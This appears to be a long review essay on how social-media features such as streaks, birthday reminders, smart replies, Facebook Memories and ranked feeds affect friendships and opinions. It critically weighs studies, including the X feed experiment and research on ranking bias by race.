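Mohanlal's interviews support part of what the states allege, since some users described pressure and some had paid. They don't establish that streaks damage young people's mental health. A jury might have considered that question in a separate case, in which two teenagers alleged that Snapchat was addictive and had contributed to their mental health problems. CBS News' *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial* reports that Snap settled on 2 November 2026, shortly before the trial.

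### Whether people value the contact

A prompt is most likely to help when two people would like to be in touch but something is holding them back. In *People are surprisingly hesitant to reach out to old friends* (2024), Aknin and Sandstrom report seven studies that suggest this is common. In the first, 91% of 441 Canadian students had lost touch with a friend they cared about, but their willingness to get in touch right away averaged only 3.3 out of 7. They mainly worried that the friend might not want to hear from them and that it would be awkward after so long. The students found the friend's birthday the most persuasive of eight possible reasons for writing.

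In the second study, people were much keener to hear from an old friend than to contact one themselves. A birthday reminder may therefore give Ruth an acceptable reason to write to Petra, as well as reminding her of the date. Petra then doesn't have to make the first move.

But people often don't write even when they have everything they need to do so. In the third study, 453 people each chose someone they wanted to hear from again, whose contact details they had and who they thought would welcome a message. They had two minutes to write the message and another minute to send it. Only 28% sent it. Some had first read a note asking them to imagine how much they would appreciate such a message, and others had read one telling them to ignore any second thoughts. Neither note made a detectable difference. In the fourth study, Aknin and Sandstrom told some participants that old friends appreciate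 these messages more than senders expect, but this didn't help either.

Practice did work. In the last study, 194 people at a British university spent three minutes either messaging current friends and acquaintances or browsing social media. Everyone could then write to an old friend, and 53% of those who had practised did so, compared with 31% of those who had browsed. Practice is a more likely explanation for the difference than browsing putting people off, because 31% is close to the rates in the earlier studies. A prompt to contact an old friend might therefore work better just after a user has been chatting with someone else than in the middle of a feed.

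People who sent a message felt happier afterwards than those who didn't, but happier people may have been more willing to write. The researchers did not ask the old friends how they felt about hearing from them. From the fourth study on, the experiments that let people send a message excluded friendships that had ended in a falling-out. The results may well apply to Ruth and Petra, but they offer little guidance on whether an app should prompt Ruth to write to Anna.

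The setting may matter as well. University at Buffalo's *Study examines how framing social media can influence connecting with friends* (2026) describes three experiments by David Lee and Daniel Kulesza with more than 1,000 participants. People led to think of a social media site as having one purpose found it a more fitting place to reconnect with a friend than people led to think of it as having several. Lee thinks this is because a personal message feels odd in a place that also offers news, shopping and entertainment. He suggests that prompts to contact people the user hasn't talked to in a while could make reconnecting feel more natural.

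Lee and Kulesza did not test such prompts, though, and they asked people how likely they were to reach out but did not count the messages they sent. This gap is significant because Aknin and Sandstrom found that people overestimate their willingness to contact old friends. Birthdays may also be an exception to Lee's explanation. The participants in *Social (Media) Graces* thought a birthday post to a lapsed friend was entirely normal on Facebook.

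This research gives little support to streaks because it concerns people who miss each other and need a reason to write. Streaks require daily contact, usually between people who are already in touch every day. Some of Mohanlal's respondents did keep streaks with people they hardly talked to, but exchanging trivial photos, such as one of the ceiling, does little to bring them closer.

### Suggested replies

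*Social (Media) Graces*, which reports on interviews about birthday posts, also describes some deliberately bad ideas for Facebook. One was a reminder that came with a draft message, so that the user only had to click. The paper presents this as something most readers would dislike. Within a few years, email and messaging apps offered something similar called "smart replies", which are short answers, such as "Sounds good!", that software generates for the user to choose from. By 2017 they made up 12% of messages sent through Gmail, according to *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023).

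Hohenstein and colleagues tested how smart replies affect conversation. They recruited 219 pairs of strangers online to discuss a policy issue for about seven minutes in an app built for the experiment. The app randomly offered Google's smart replies to both people, one of them or neither. Participants could not see whether their partner had the feature or which of their partner's messages came from it.

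Smart replies made up about 14% of messages, and people who had the feature sent about 10% more messages per minute. The researchers, like the LinkedIn team, used instrumental variables, relying on the random choice of who was offered smart replies to estimate how using them affected the other person. When people used more smart replies, their partners rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

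Suspicion had the opposite association. The more people believed their partner was using smart replies, the less close they felt to that partner, whom they also considered less cooperative and more domineering. Their guesses were only weakly related to the partner's actual use. The link between suspicion and these judgments is a correlation, and the cause could run the other way, since someone who finds a partner cold or clumsy may be quicker to suspect them of using smart replies.

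In the first experiment, people also wrote more positively when their partner used more smart replies, even in messages they composed themselves. A second experiment, with 291 pairs, compared Google's suggestions with positive ones, negative ones and none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with Google's or the positive ones. Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having none. When the researchers left the suggested messages out of the analysis, the differences almost disappeared.

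The second experiment therefore suggests that smart replies change a conversation mainly because people send them, and much less because people start to write differently. According to *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), an earlier study by Mieczkowski and colleagues similarly found that smart replies were more positive than human messages but did not make the messages users wrote themselves more positive.

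Friends differ from strangers who seem warm after seven minutes of discussing policy. They know each other's writing, so Petra might notice if Ruth suddenly sounded like everybody else. They may also care more about who chose the words. *Human 2.0?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and relationships, finds that people often see a message as less authentic and trust it less if they believe AI was involved, especially when the message matters emotionally. The sender's apparent lack of effort seems to bother them more than the AI itself. Much of this evidence comes from people judging imaginary situations, and experiments with live conversations have had more mixed results. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* did not find that AI changed how people saw a text message.

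The complaint about effort is the same one people made about birthday posts. Once Petra knows that Facebook reminded Ruth of the date, she can infer less from the greeting about whether Ruth remembers her. She can infer even less if software also wrote the greeting. Petra can easily guess that Ruth got a reminder, because Facebook sends them to her too, but people in the experiment were poor at guessing who had used smart replies. If the app labelled suggested messages, Petra might think less of Ruth's greeting, but without a label, Ruth may get credit for warm words that the software wrote.

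## Features that bring back old posts and photos

Birthday reminders and streaks prompt people to send something new, while other features show people their own old posts and photos, which they can share again. Facebook's On This Day, launched in March 2015, showed users what they had posted on the same date in earlier years. According to Facebook's *Introducing On This Day* (2015), nobody else could see these memories unless the user shared them.

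A year later, 60 million people were visiting the On This Day page daily and 155 million had signed up for its notifications, according to The Next Web's *On this day, Facebook launched On This Day* (2016). In 2018, Facebook made On This Day part of a larger section called Memories. Hod's *All of Your Facebook Memories Are Now in One Place* put the daily users of On This Day at more than 90 million. The two daily figures may not be comparable, because the earlier one counts visits to a page and the later one counts "use", which could include seeing memories in a feed.

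### How Facebook chose what to bring back

In *Facebook memories*, Artie Konrad (2017) describes the research behind the feature, which he did for the company. When he asked people what role Facebook should play in reminiscing, they said they wanted reminders of fun, interesting and important moments. To identify these posts, he had people sort their own memories into themes such as holidays, achievements, food and family. Nearly 100 people came to the lab, according to Business Insider's *How Facebook decides which memories to show you*.

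Konrad then surveyed Facebook users who had recently seen a memory, asking what it was about and how much they had enjoyed it. People very much enjoyed family photos, especially photos of children, because they liked to see how much the children had grown. He also analysed the words in old posts to see which posts people shared again. People were more likely to reshare posts with words like "miss", as in "miss your face", and less likely to reshare posts about food. Business Insider reports that people also felt uncomfortable seeing memories with swear words or sexual content.

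The themes helped shape the model that ranked memories. Facebook's engineers also gave it the user's age and country, the type of post and how many years old the post was. Facebook showed more memories in the feed to people who often shared them and fewer to people who often dismissed them.

Konrad's survey measured enjoyment and his analysis of words measured sharing, but people don't always share what they enjoy or enjoy what resembles the posts they share. Suppose Ruth once wrote "miss your face" under a photo of Anna, the close friend she later fell out with. Software that favours such words would favour this post, although Ruth may now find it painful. She might also spend a minute enjoying an old photo of her grandmother without sharing it. A product manager told Business Insider that one of the team's measures of success was the number of people sharing memories, which would not have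 captured Ruth's enjoyment of that photo.

Konrad knew that the meaning of a memory can change. Psychologists call it a "contamination sequence" when a good memory turns bad, for instance after a break-up, and a "redemption sequence" when a bad one turns good. Facebook tried to filter out posts about violence, accidents and failed ventures. But a post about someone's first day in a job may have dozens of congratulations beneath it that will still be there after the person has left. Konrad accepted that some of these posts would get past any filter, which is one reason the company let users hide particular people and dates.

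The choice of date matters too. Jacobsen (2022), in *When is the right time to remember?*, interviewed 26 users of Timehop, an app that collects a person's old posts and photos from several services, and held four focus groups about similar features. He argues that timing affects how much a memory matters to people, and that an anniversary can make it feel more momentous. Participants also described memories that appeared at a bad time. Software can easily calculate an anniversary, but a reminder based only on the date can bring back wedding photos after a divorce.

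### What users can hide

Facebook's automatic filter for former partners and blocked people covered only the memories it placed in the feed. In 2016, anyone who followed a notification to the On This Day page could still come across an ex unless they had hidden that person themselves. A friend of Business Insider's reporter had hidden an ex but still saw him in a photo where nobody had tagged him. Several of the reporter's other friends did not know they could hide people.

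At the time, Facebook offered no way to switch the feature off completely. Some users worked around this by hiding every date from the start of their account to a point in the distant future.

Users now have more control. According to a guide from AARP, an American organisation for older people, they can choose to receive all memories, only highlights or none. They can also hide people and dates and, in the phone app, keywords. Google and Apple let people hide someone by face, which could help hide an ex who isn't tagged. Google's *Set up & manage your face groups* describes two levels. "Show less" stops memories about a person but may leave them in group photos, while "Blocked" is meant to remove them from those too. Google warns that hiding faces may not work perfectly. In Apple's Photos app, users can choose to see a person less often or never, according to Apple's *Feature a person, a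 place, or memory less often in Photos*.

Facebook has since begun to draw on photos that people have not posted. Meta's *New Facebook Feature Suggests Edits and Collages to Share* (2025) announced a feature for the United States and Canada that searches the photos on a user's phone and suggests collages and edits. It reached the EU and the UK in April 2026, according to Meta's *Now Rolling Out* (2026), and its suggestions can appear in Stories, the feed and Memories. Users have to switch it on, and only they see the suggestions until they share one. In June, Meta's *New AI Tools to Help You Make Things Happen on Facebook* (2026) announced collage templates, including one for time spent with friends in the last month.

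Photos on a phone usually have no Facebook tags, so a filter that relied on tags would miss Anna. Meta does not say in these announcements whether people hidden in Memories are also left out of the collages. A collage of friends from last month can include only those Ruth photographed. Her closest friend in Bristol may be missing because the two of them spend their evenings talking and don't take photos.

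### Encounters with former partners

For *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?* (2019), Pinter, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 19 American adults who had come across upsetting content about an ex-partner on Facebook. Ten had seen painful memories in On This Day. Six had seen something upsetting in the News Feed, such as news of an ex's new relationship. Eleven had come across an ex in shared spaces, such as groups, event pages and the comments under a mutual friend's photo. Some people had encounters in more than one of these places.

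The memories in On This Day often looked happy. One man going through a difficult divorce saw an old message in which his wife called him the best husband ever. Another had deleted everything he could find on his timeline about a past relationship, but On This Day then showed him posts that had never appeared there.

Blocking offered limited protection because a relationship usually connects many more people than the two whose accounts a block separates. One woman blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends. Facebook then suggested that she befriend relatives of his new girlfriend. Another woman deleted or hid the photos of her ex-boyfriend on her profile, but her family still had some on theirs. When she removed her name from those photos, her relatives asked why she was angry with them. A third kept seeing posts about her former mother-in-law's blog, which described her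 ex-husband's daily life and his wedding to someone else.

Pinter and colleagues call these surrounding connections the "social periphery". People want to keep many of these relationships. The man who saw his wife's old message still liked her aunt and uncle, and could not decide where he would stop if he began blocking people. When he learned during the interview that he could hide his wife from On This Day, he hesitated, because they had spent 13 years together and he wondered what else he would lose.

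Only four of the 19 had unfriended or blocked people on Facebook, and seven were still Facebook friends with their exes. Some felt that unfriending was too final, or hoped to be friends again later. The database therefore still recorded a friendship where the person wanted some distance. Tie strength is an equally poor guide to whether someone wants distance. By Granovetter's criteria, such as time spent together and mutual confiding, two people who have just divorced may have one of the strongest ties in either of their lives.

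Hiding everything connected with an ex would create other problems. Pinter and colleagues give the example of a play starring a mutual friend. A user would probably want to hear about the play, but not through a notice that their ex is going. The software could announce the play and show the guest list only to people who look for it. But then the user might meet the ex at the theatre without warning, which could be worse than seeing the notice.

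### Survivors of abuse

Some resurfaced photos show a person who is dangerous to the user. For *Social Media “Ghosts”*, Little (2023) interviewed twelve survivors of gender-based violence and examined how much control the Facebook Memories settings offered. She found that photos of abusive former partners triggered survivors, made the abuser seem inescapable and left survivors feeling less in control of their lives. One woman, called Nyla in the University of Alberta's *Ghosts in the machine* (2023), said her heart stopped when she opened Facebook and saw a photo of her former abuser.

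Survivors may have many photos of their abuser, because 80 to 90% of them know the abuser, according to the University of Alberta. Unfriending him does not necessarily keep him out of Memories. To hide him using the settings, survivors also have to search for his name before the first photo appears.

Little proposes keeping Memories off until a user turns it on, and letting users flag a photo as soon as they see it. She attributes the present design to a masculinist bias, although she describes its support for abusers' aims as unintentional. Her proposals do not depend on that explanation, because a design team without this bias could still have built the feature for the majority who enjoy it, and survivors would face the same photos.

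The case against an opt-in is that some people would miss memories they turn out to value. Kimberly Czubek told Business Insider that she cried each time she checked On This Day after her husband's sudden death. But she came to appreciate seeing photos and videos of him without having to dig for them, and on the anniversary of his death she could see how much stronger she had become. She might not have switched on the feature in the first weeks of grief. Still, an app could ask her again later, whereas it could not undo showing Nyla the photo.

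These interviews establish that such encounters happen and explain why the available settings failed to prevent them. They can't show how common the encounters are, because Pinter and colleagues looked for people who had already had an upsetting experience. Ten out of 19 is therefore not an estimate of the share of all users whom On This Day upsets. Participants also had to guess why the software had shown them something. The interviews can't show how people would have felt without seeing the photos, since someone going through a divorce has plenty of other reminders.

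### What people remember

Seeing an old photo again might also change what people can remember. In *How Facebook Learns While You Forget*, the psychologist Julia Shaw advises caution with these features because small prompts can have important effects on personal memories. Laboratory research suggests two ways this could happen.

Recalling something makes it easier to recall later. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006), Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students read a short passage, then either reread it or write down as much of it as they could remember. Five minutes later, those who had reread it recalled slightly more of its ideas, 81% compared with 75%. After a week, those who had practised recalling it remembered more, 56% compared with 42%.

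Recalling some things can make related things harder to recall, as Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork showed in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (1994). People studied pairs of words such as "fruit" and "orange", with several examples from each category, then practised recalling half of the examples from half of the categories. On a later test they recalled 74% of the practised examples, 38% of the unpractised examples from the same categories, and 49% of the examples from categories they had not practised at all. Practising "orange" had apparently made "banana" harder to recall, probably because both words compete when a person thinks of fruit.

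If friends work like categories in memory, each photo of Anna on the beach could strengthen Ruth's memory of that day and weaken her memories of other days with Anna. Since people mostly post happy moments, the weakened memories might include the arguments, and Ruth could then remember the friendship as better than it was. Her memories of friends who rarely appear in photos would get little practice.

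That is a large extrapolation from experiments with lists of words. The participants practised each word several times within minutes, while a photo may return once a year. A photo also shows much of what a person would otherwise have to remember, so glancing at it is closer to rereading a passage than to recalling it. The effect may depend on whether Ruth scrolls on or stops to think about who else was at the beach.

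In *Replicating autobiographical memory research using social media* (2021), the psychologist Jennifer Talarico used Timehop to test her own memory over 150 days. The app showed her 170 old posts and photos, choosing them by date without trying to predict which ones she would like. Of these, 117 concerned specific events, and she recorded whether she remembered each event.

She remembered just under half of the events. She had forgotten three of the 26 from the year before and 19 of the 22 from five years before. Many of the forgotten events were snowstorms or sports matches, which had blurred into others of the same kind. She remembered about three-quarters of the events when the reminder included an image, compared with 30% when it was only text. The images may not explain the whole difference, because people tend to take photos on the days they are most likely to remember anyway.

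Talarico's results show which events she could still remember when a reminder arrived, but not how the reminder affected her memory afterwards, because she did not retest herself or compare these events with others that Timehop had left out. She was also the only participant, and an expert on memory.

A platform could test whether reminders strengthen memories by withholding a random half of each volunteer's old photos from them for a year. Researchers would then ask volunteers about the events in both halves and the people who were there. If reminders do strengthen memories, volunteers should remember more about the events in the photos they saw. To find out whether reminders also weaken related memories, the researchers would need to withhold every photo of some randomly chosen friends. They could then ask about occasions that nobody photographed, and check whether volunteers remember fewer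 occasions with the friends whose photos they kept seeing than with the friends whose photos were withheld.

### Mood

Facebook has claimed more about mood than about memory. When it launched Memories, Hod, a product manager, wrote that research suggests looking back in this way can improve people's mood and general well-being, without naming the research. Before joining the company, Konrad had found in experiments that looking back on recent experiences can sometimes improve mood, partly because people savour them. This finding was one reason Facebook began offering monthly and seasonal recaps.

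Much of the research on nostalgia concerns people who decide to reminisce and choose what to think about. Talarico points out that Timehop users decide whether to open the app but not what it shows them. Facebook users have even less choice, since a memory can appear in a feed they opened for some other reason. The people Pinter and colleagues interviewed were not looking for their exes when they came across them.

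Talarico noted a change in her mood 21 times. She felt somewhat happy 15 times and very happy twice, and the other four changes included one of sadness and one of bittersweet jealousy. Most of the events she remembered were pleasant to begin with. She kept using Timehop after the study because she enjoyed it, though her records contain little evidence that it benefited her much. The pleasure may build up slowly, or her questions may have been too crude to detect it.

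### Renewed contact

Only eight of the reminders led Talarico to do anything. In seven cases she shared the memory with someone who had been there, and they reminisced together. The eighth, a post about an earlier Academy Awards party, prompted her to print mock ballots for the next one. Talarico also cites a study of Pensieve, another tool that reminds people of their past. Its users mentioned contacting people who had shared an event with them.

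The 117 events led to only seven conversations, but each was with a person who had a reason to care about the memory. An old photo may also make it easier to write to a lapsed friend. It offers an excuse, as a birthday does, but also gives the two people something to talk about, which a birthday does not. Talarico did not record whether any of the seven had been out of touch with her, and one was her spouse, whom she would have spoken to that day anyway.

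Sharing a memory on Facebook is different from sending it to someone who was there. If Ruth posts the beach photo for all 240 of her friends, her colleagues may like it and her aunt may ask where it was taken. Anna might take it as an invitation to make up, or she might never see it, but Facebook would count one more shared memory either way.

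## Feeds and whom people follow: the experiment on X

On X, about half of the posts in users' timelines in 2024 came from accounts they did not follow (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, 2024). A user who likes one of these posts may follow its author, so a feed can add to a person's connections without suggesting accounts to follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested whether X's ranked feed changes whom people follow and what they think about politics.

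### How the experiment worked

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. "For you" ranked posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow. "Following" showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Because anyone could switch between them, the researchers could run their experiment without X's help.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 people completed a first survey, and 4,965 of them completed a second one about seven weeks later. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it.

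This amounted to two experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, comparing those who stayed with those who moved to the ranked feed shows the effect of switching ranking on. Among people who started on the ranked feed, the same comparison shows the effect of switching it off.

Most participants kept to their assigned feed. In the second survey, 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded which feed they were using, and 89% of them were on their assigned feed. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by assigned feed, including those who had ignored the instructions. This keeps the groups comparable, but it probably makes the effects look slightly smaller than if everyone had complied.

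The evidence about whom people follow comes from a smaller sample. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers collect the names of the accounts they followed, and just 556 of these participants had started on the chronological feed. The researchers collected each list once, after the second survey, so they couldn't see which accounts a person had added during the experiment. Instead, they relied on random assignment to make the groups' lists similar at the start.

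### What the ranked feed showed

The browser extension also saved the first 100 posts each person would see in each feed, and a language model sorted them by political leaning and type of account. Political activists wrote 27% of the posts in the ranked feed and 22% in the chronological one. The share from news organisations was lower in the ranked feed, at 11% compared with 27%. Conservative posts made up 17% of the ranked feed and 15% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33% of the ranked feed and 32% of the chronological one.

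Posts in the ranked feed also had far more likes, averaging 13,212 compared with 2,781. X may therefore have favoured conservative posts only because they attracted more engagement. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, takes this view in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He suggests that ranking for engagement could favour other political views in another country.

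### Opinions and follows

The table gives the main results for all four groups, as percentages.

| | Started chronological, stayed | Started chronological, moved to ranked | Started ranked, stayed | Started ranked, moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shared Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Found investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
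| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Followed political activists | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 11.8 |

Switching the ranked feed on moved opinions to the right. People gave more priority to issues that Republicans tend to consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were more likely to regard the criminal investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable, and less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. A combined score for all the questions about policy and current events moved right by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Switching the ranked feed off produced no detectable change in any of these opinions.

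The change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. But the sample was too small to test this reliably, particularly as only 21% of participants were Republicans.

Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. These estimates were close to zero and quite precise. Neither switch detectably affected wellbeing. People who moved to the ranked feed were less likely to cut down on X, but were no more or less satisfied with their lives.

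Switching the ranked feed on also raised the figure for following conservative accounts from 8.0% to 11.7%. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as the chance that a person followed any such account, but it is probably the average share of a user's followed accounts that were conservative. A chart of their follow results uses the label "Conservative share". They also report a margin of error of just over three points either way, while a difference between two percentages of people would have a margin of about five in a sample of only 556. If the figure is a share of accounts, someone who follows 200 accounts would follow about seven more conservative ones after switching. If it is a share of people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

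The result for activists is less certain. The simple comparison shows a rise from 12.0% to 14.4%, with a margin of error that just includes zero (P = 0.061). The effect is statistically significant after adjustment for participants' initial characteristics, such as age, education and party (P = 0.036), but evidence that depends on such an adjustment is fairly weak. The adjusted result is stronger for conservative activists alone (P = 0.010), who account for the whole increase. The researchers detected no change in how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed.

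### How a follow could outlast the feed

Switching on X's ranked feed changed users' opinions, but switching it off did not. This surprised Gauthier and colleagues at first, according to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026). They propose that the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. Suppose the ranked feed shows Ruth a funny post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows the activist. If she later turns off the ranking, she will still see everything the activist posts, because the chronological feed shows posts from every account she follows.

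The researchers tested part of this explanation using the browser extension, which could record a person's chronological feed even while that person was using the ranked one. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked feed would have seen more conservative posts if they had switched back. Conservative accounts' share of their chronological feed was 9 percentage points (60%) higher than in the group that stayed on the chronological feed. This difference did not exist before the experiment.

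This is good evidence that new follows change what a later chronological feed contains. The size of the change is uncertain, because the margin of error runs from about 3 to 15 points. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the other participants, about 140 of them had started on the chronological feed.

It's harder to show that the follows caused the change in opinion. People who had moved to the ranked feed were still using it when they answered the second survey, so posts it showed them from accounts they never followed might have changed their minds. In that case, their opinions might have drifted back within weeks after they left the ranked feed, even if they kept every new follow.

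### Whether the effect lasts

The claim that the ranked feed's effects last rests on a comparison between different people, because nobody in the experiment switched the feed on and then off again. People who had long used the ranked feed did not change when they left it, so Gauthier and colleagues infer that its earlier influence on them had lasted. But the result would be the same if the feed had never influenced them.

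The four groups in the table give some evidence on whether the ranked feed's influence lasts. If it does, people who used that feed before the experiment should resemble people who switched to it during the experiment, whichever feed the earlier users ended on. Their opinions were similar. Anti-Zelensky sentiment was 40% or 41% in the three groups that used the ranked feed before or during the experiment, compared with 33% in the group that stayed on the chronological feed.

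The pattern for follows is weaker. People who had started on the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at a rate of about 10%, roughly midway between the two groups that had started on the chronological feed. Those who stayed on the ranked feed throughout followed activists at a rate of 12.5%, barely above the 12.0% for those who stayed on the chronological feed. If the ranked feed steadily led people to follow activists and they kept those follows, its long-standing users should have followed activists at a more clearly higher rate.

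However, people chose their original feeds, so these comparisons are not between randomly assigned groups. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have been to college and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted the groups to match on such characteristics, and their results barely changed. They could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured. They acknowledge, for example, that a desire for control might lead someone to choose the chronological feed and also change how that person reacts to a ranked one.

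Many of the people on the chronological feed had probably used the ranked one before. Twitter introduced it in 2016, and by 2023 users had to opt out to avoid it. The experiment therefore measured how switching to the 2023 version of the ranked feed affected experienced users. The effect may be different for people who join X and see a ranked feed for the first time.

Some accounts of the study overstate the evidence. The University of St.Gallen says that continued follows explain why switching the algorithmic feed on had a different effect from switching it off, whereas the paper says only that they help explain it. The publisher's press release, in Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, presents the lasting effect as a finding. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, more accurately tells Science Media Centre Spain that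 this persistence is a hypothesis.

A longer experiment could test this hypothesis by moving people to the ranked feed for seven weeks and then returning them all to the chronological one. If the researchers also removed the new follows for a random half of the users, with their permission, they could find out whether any lasting change in opinion depended on those follows.

Following a public account is also very different from making a friend. If Ruth follows an activist with a million followers, the activist will probably never know she exists. Gauthier and colleagues sorted accounts into types such as activists, news outlets and entertainment, but did not measure whether people got in touch or lost touch with anyone they knew.

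### The earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram

A larger experiment had already tested what happens when people lose a ranked feed. Guess and colleagues, academics working with Meta, ran it on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election and published the results in *Science* in 2023. They recruited people through invitations at the top of their feeds and randomly gave some of them a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one (Iyer 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*).

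The change lasted three months. On Facebook, the chronological feed cut the share of uncivil content by almost half but raised the share from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. People in this group liked, commented and reshared less, and spent much less time on the platforms. Some of them replaced one ranked feed with another. In Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers*, Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, says that people with a chronological feed on Facebook used Instagram more, and those with one on Instagram used TikTok more.

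Even so, the researchers found no significant effect on polarisation, knowledge of the election or whether people voted. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the connections people kept can explain this. People on Facebook and Instagram had used a ranked feed for years, and they still had the same friends and followed the same accounts after losing it. On this view, the 2020 experiment started too late to measure the feed's influence.

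The two studies can be compared directly on the effect of switching the ranked feed off, which had no detectable political effect in either. But some of the 2020 results can be explained without lasting follows. On X, switching the ranked feed on did not change how people felt about the two parties, so there was no such effect to last. If Facebook's feed was similar in this respect, switching it off would not have changed those feelings either.

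The explanation is more useful for opinions about particular issues, which did change on X. Even there, the 2020 experiment examined whether people moved further apart, while the study of X looked for a shift in one direction. The platforms differ too. Many Facebook friends know each other from school or work, whereas people on X often follow public figures, so a ranked feed may have more influence over whom people follow on X. Testing whether this difference matters would require an experiment that switches ranking on for Facebook users who have gone without it.

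Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in experiments where researchers paid people to leave a platform. Leaving Facebook for a time in 2018 reduced political polarisation, which fits the explanation because people who deactivate their accounts stop seeing posts from everyone they follow. But they also stop seeing advertisements, groups and arguments in the comments, so the result doesn't show that follows are responsible.

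In both studies, as in other experiments on social networks, other people's feeds could also affect the participants. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises this objection to the 2020 experiment, noting that ranking may influence opinion by changing what people post. That effect would also reach people with a chronological feed.

### Whose posts Facebook puts first

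A ranked feed also affects existing friendships. Colin can stay on Ruth's friend list for years while his posts rarely appear near the top of her feed, whereas on a chronological feed she would see them if she scrolled far enough.

In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport and colleagues examined whether Facebook's ranking favours friends of the user's own race. In video interviews, 662 American users shared their screens and went through the first 60 items in their feed, rating from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each friend's post. The interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. Participants did not know that the study was about race.

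Posts by friends of the user's own race appeared, on average, 1.19 places higher than posts the user wanted to see just as much from friends of other races. The ratings showed no clear preference for either group. The researchers repeated the study with 200 people in India, comparing Hindus and Muslims, and found a similar gap of 1.11 places.

Friend suggestions gave a different result. Of the American participants, 436 also went through their first 60 suggestions in "People You May Know", and the researchers found that these did not detectably favor people of the user's own race. The margin of error rules out an advantage of more than about a fifth of a place in the list. The Indian result was also close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out a gap of more than half a place.

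Agan and colleagues think the difference arises because people scroll through posts almost automatically but think more carefully about whom to befriend. Quick decisions tend to be more prejudiced, and software that learns from them may copy the prejudice. In a separate survey, 300 people reported thinking harder about friend suggestions than about posts.

The researchers tested this idea by having people choose films recommended by strangers. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Participants who had to hurry favoured recommenders like themselves by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for those with plenty of time. Software trained on the hurried choices then ranked such recommenders 2.7 places higher than others, while software trained on the slower choices ranked them about one place higher. In a second experiment,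 with white men only, neither hurried nor unhurried participants showed a clear preference. The software trained on hurried choices was still more biased, but this experiment gives less support to the idea that hurrying makes people more prejudiced.

The comparison between the feed and the suggestions also has a weakness, because the researchers asked how much people wanted to see each post but only how familiar they were with each suggested person. Someone may recognise a former colleague without wanting to befriend him. The feed and the suggestions also differ in many ways besides how quickly people respond to them, and nobody outside Facebook could vary these differences one at a time.

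The results also don't show that friend suggestions treat all groups equally. The researchers looked at the order of the first 60 names, not at who was missing from the list. If most of Ruth's friends are white and the software looks for friends of friends, the people it selects for ranking may be mainly white.

A gap of about one place in 60 is small for a single visit, but it could grow if people react mostly to what they see first, because the software learns from those reactions. Agan and colleagues give some evidence for this from 104 users. Friends of the user's own race had written 45% of the posts that users most wanted to see, 50% of the first ten posts in the feed and 60% of the last ten posts that users had liked, commented on or otherwise reacted to. The software would learn from users' reactions, even though these favoured friends of their own race more than their ratings did.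 One remedy the researchers suggest is to correct the ranking using what people say they want.

### Time spent on friends' posts

Friends' posts now compete more with strangers' videos than with one another. In November 2025, the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Meta held an illegal monopoly. Its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) reports that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, viewing content from friends. Over the previous two years, friends' share had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. Meanwhile, the share of time spent on Reels, which are short videos recommended from strangers' accounts, more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram.

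People can spend a smaller share of their time on friends' posts without spending fewer minutes on them. When Meta withheld Reels from a random group of Instagram users, those who had Reels spent almost 50% more time on the app than those who didn't. Suppose Ruth used to spend an hour a day on Instagram, including 20 minutes on friends' posts. If Reels add half an hour and she still spends 20 minutes on friends' posts, their share drops from 33% to 22%. The extra half-hour may still have come from something else, such as an evening with a friend.

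If the minutes did fall, the ranking may not be the reason. The court found that people had become less willing to post publicly and preferred to message a friend or a group chat, partly because smartphones had made that easy. According to an internal Instagram presentation, the ranking was unlikely to have caused the drop in friends' posts, and the app was running out of such posts to show. Ruth might see less of her friends on Facebook because she now talks to them on WhatsApp, which could be better for their friendship.

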